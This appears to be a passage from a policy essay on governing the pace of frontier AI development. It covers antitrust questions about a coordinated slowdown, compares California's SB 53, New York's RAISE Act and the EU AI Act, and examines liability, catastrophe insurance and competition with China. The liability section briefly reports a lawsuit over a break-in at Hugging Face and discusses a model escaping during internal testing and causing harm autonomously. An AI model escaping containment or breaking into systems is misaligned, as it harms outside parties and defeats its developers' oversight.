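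AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

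A court may soon have to decide whether AI companies illegally agreed to slow down. A September lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of doing so at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To prove an agreement, the plaintiffs will need more than four similar statements on one Saturday, since companies may reach the same decision separately. A law requiring every company to test for longer would avoid the problem, because they wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.

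### What California, New York and the European Union require

Three sets of rules already apply, or will soon apply, to several frontier developers at once. They measure a model's size partly by the number of calculations used to train it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
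| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same companies | Providers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, in most cases |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code's safety chapter |
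| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models that only its own staff use. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

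SB 53 sets no safety standard for models and requires no outside audit. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. So the law holds every large developer to its own framework. A developer that promises strict safeguards gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that makes vague promises. The most careful company can therefore face the greatest legal risk, nearly the opposite of what a common rule should achieve.

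The fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which earns $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. SB 53 probably has more effect through publicity, incident reports and employees who come forward than through its penalties.

The RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but sets a much shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

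The EU's rules come closest to a common standard. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice details how companies can comply. Signatories agree to follow their own frameworks, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and usually bring in independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

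A signatory may go ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. The code has no clause that relaxes this when a rival's safeguards are weaker. It lets a company do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model, but the company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a careless rival's model wouldn't qualify. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could try to add a clause that compares its model with rivals' models, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave companies free to include such a clause in their frameworks.

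For a company with OpenAI's revenue, the highest EU fine would be about $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. An early release that raised annual revenue by 5% would bring in $2.5 billion, though not all of that would be profit. The stronger sanction is the European Commission's power to restrict a model or order it off the market. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how willing it is to use those powers.

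Congress has passed no comparable law, though members had proposed three major bills by early December 2026. According to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Of the measures in the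 three bills, requiring approval before release would do the most to remove the advantage of rushing.

### Liability as a price on harm

Regulators set rules for companies before an accident, whereas under liability a company chooses its own precautions and pays afterwards for the harm it causes. If courts were predictable, a developer could buy safeguards whenever they cost less than the expected damages.

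Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove only that the product or activity caused the harm. Under the more common rule of negligence, the person must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts can find that it failed even if its rivals did no better. In a well-known 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about with working radios. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that relies on a competitor clause might therefore comply with its own framework and still be held liable in court.

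On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, in a case that will test how far liability reaches. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites evidence about foreseeability from a New York Times report based on company emails. According to that report, OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, and executives had pressed for faster testing.

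OpenAI also faces a class action accusing it of violating California's law against computer break-ins in the same incident. It can't defend itself by saying that its models caused the harm autonomously, because a California statute that took effect in January 2026 bars that defense for companies that develop or use AI.

If California wins, every developer will have to assume that it can owe damages when a model escapes during an internal test, and will have a reason to spend more on containment before any new law passes. If OpenAI settles, as Character.AI did with five families, its rivals will learn how much the company was willing to pay but not what the law requires. Either way, the case may take years, and developers will release many more models in that time.

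### When insurance makes companies safer

Liability gives a company only a weak incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. Better safeguards that halved that chance would save society $500 million a year on average but save the developer only $100 million, because it can't lose more than $20 billion.

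Now suppose the developer has to insure the full $100 billion. If the insurer charges the expected loss, adopting the safeguards cuts the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer has the right incentive. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same. The safeguards then save the developer nothing, and it has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Economists call this loss of caution "moral hazard".

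In this example, insurance makes the developer more careful only if the premium reflects more than a fifth of the reduction in risk. That threshold is the company's assets divided by the size of the harm. Even an insurer that knows fairly little about the risk can therefore make the developer more careful when an accident would cost far more than the company owns.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory and the history of other industries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't pay for the research. He asks what weakens a company's caution before it buys insurance, and whether the insurer has the means and motive to correct this. Insurers can monitor a company, make it pay part of each loss, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. Some have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter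 rules, but others have underpriced policies to win customers, settled for superficial checks or helped companies hide information.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, since customers do little to discourage them. Frontier AI has this problem, along with fierce competition and what Trout sees as overconfident founders. He doesn't expect ordinary insurance markets to handle these risks. He proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that the developer owns to cover itself.

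His conditions fit frontier AI unevenly. Some developers are now rich enough to pay for a large accident themselves. If the company in the example had $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised in November, insurance would help only if the premium reflected more than 80% of the change in risk. Insurance is more useful against even larger disasters, but Anthropic warns that these could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

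Operators of US nuclear plants have a financial interest in each other's safety. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the plants have to contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. A mutual insurer could create the same interest among AI developers, which now mostly gain when a rival has a setback. But its members might also agree on lenient standards, and none of them would want a rival's representatives to see its confidential data.

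Pricing the risk would be harder than it is for power plants. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes, and developers can release several new models during a one-year policy. A single flaw could also affect millions of users at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on gains in one place to cover losses in another. If several insurers competed, the one that asked the fewest questions might win the most business. A single specialised insurer would avoid that problem, but developers couldn't switch to another if it became complacent or charged too much.

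Insurance may be more useful for inspection than for pricing. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to hire a strict auditor, while a developer hiring its own auditor does not. If insurance were compulsory, the insurer could also demand the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, and a developer that refused would have no cover. This would work even if premiums were only roughly accurate, as long as the insurer had enough of its own money at stake.

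### Large firms, outdated rules and foreign rivals

Some critics see common rules as a way for the biggest companies to shut out smaller ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. The critics' concern makes some economic sense. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.01% for OpenAI. The accord's six signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which companies outside the group may later have to follow.

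Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small companies from the most extensive duties, as California and New York do, and by tying the duties to how dangerous a model is. Parts of the technology industry have also fought strict rules, although the objection assumes that the industry wants them. A draft of the June 2026 executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, including Sacks, and the final version allowed 30 days. Amodei has supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power could be used against Anthropic's own models, and whether it would bind Anthropic as tightly as everyone else matters more than his motives.

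Rules can also go out of date. California and New York define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less. Some terms also have no agreed meaning. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because experts don't agree on how to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. It added that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them.

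Lawmakers can let a regulator update technical details without a new vote, as the European Commission can already do with the computing threshold in the AI Act. However, companies can lobby officials to weaken a rule that is easy to update. Lawmakers can also begin with duties that don't depend on difficult measurements, such as a minimum testing period, access for outside evaluators and prompt incident reports. A requirement to test for three months may be crude, but a regulator can easily check it and rivals can't interpret it differently.

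The hardest objection is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian governments allows, and that going further would create serious national security risks.

If a law adds two months of testing to every model, a six-month lead would shrink to four months and stay there. Each release would come two months later, but the delays don't add up as long as the developer keeps working on the next model during testing. A limit on the speed of research, by contrast, would keep shrinking the lead for as long as the limit lasted.

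The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. A Chinese company that sells there has to meet them, but the rules can't control what it does at home, and they give little protection against weights that anyone can download. Governments need agreements with each other to address those gaps. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but Trump said a few days later that he saw no reason to do more while America was ahead. His reasoning is the same as that of the leading firm in a race, and a national law can't change it.
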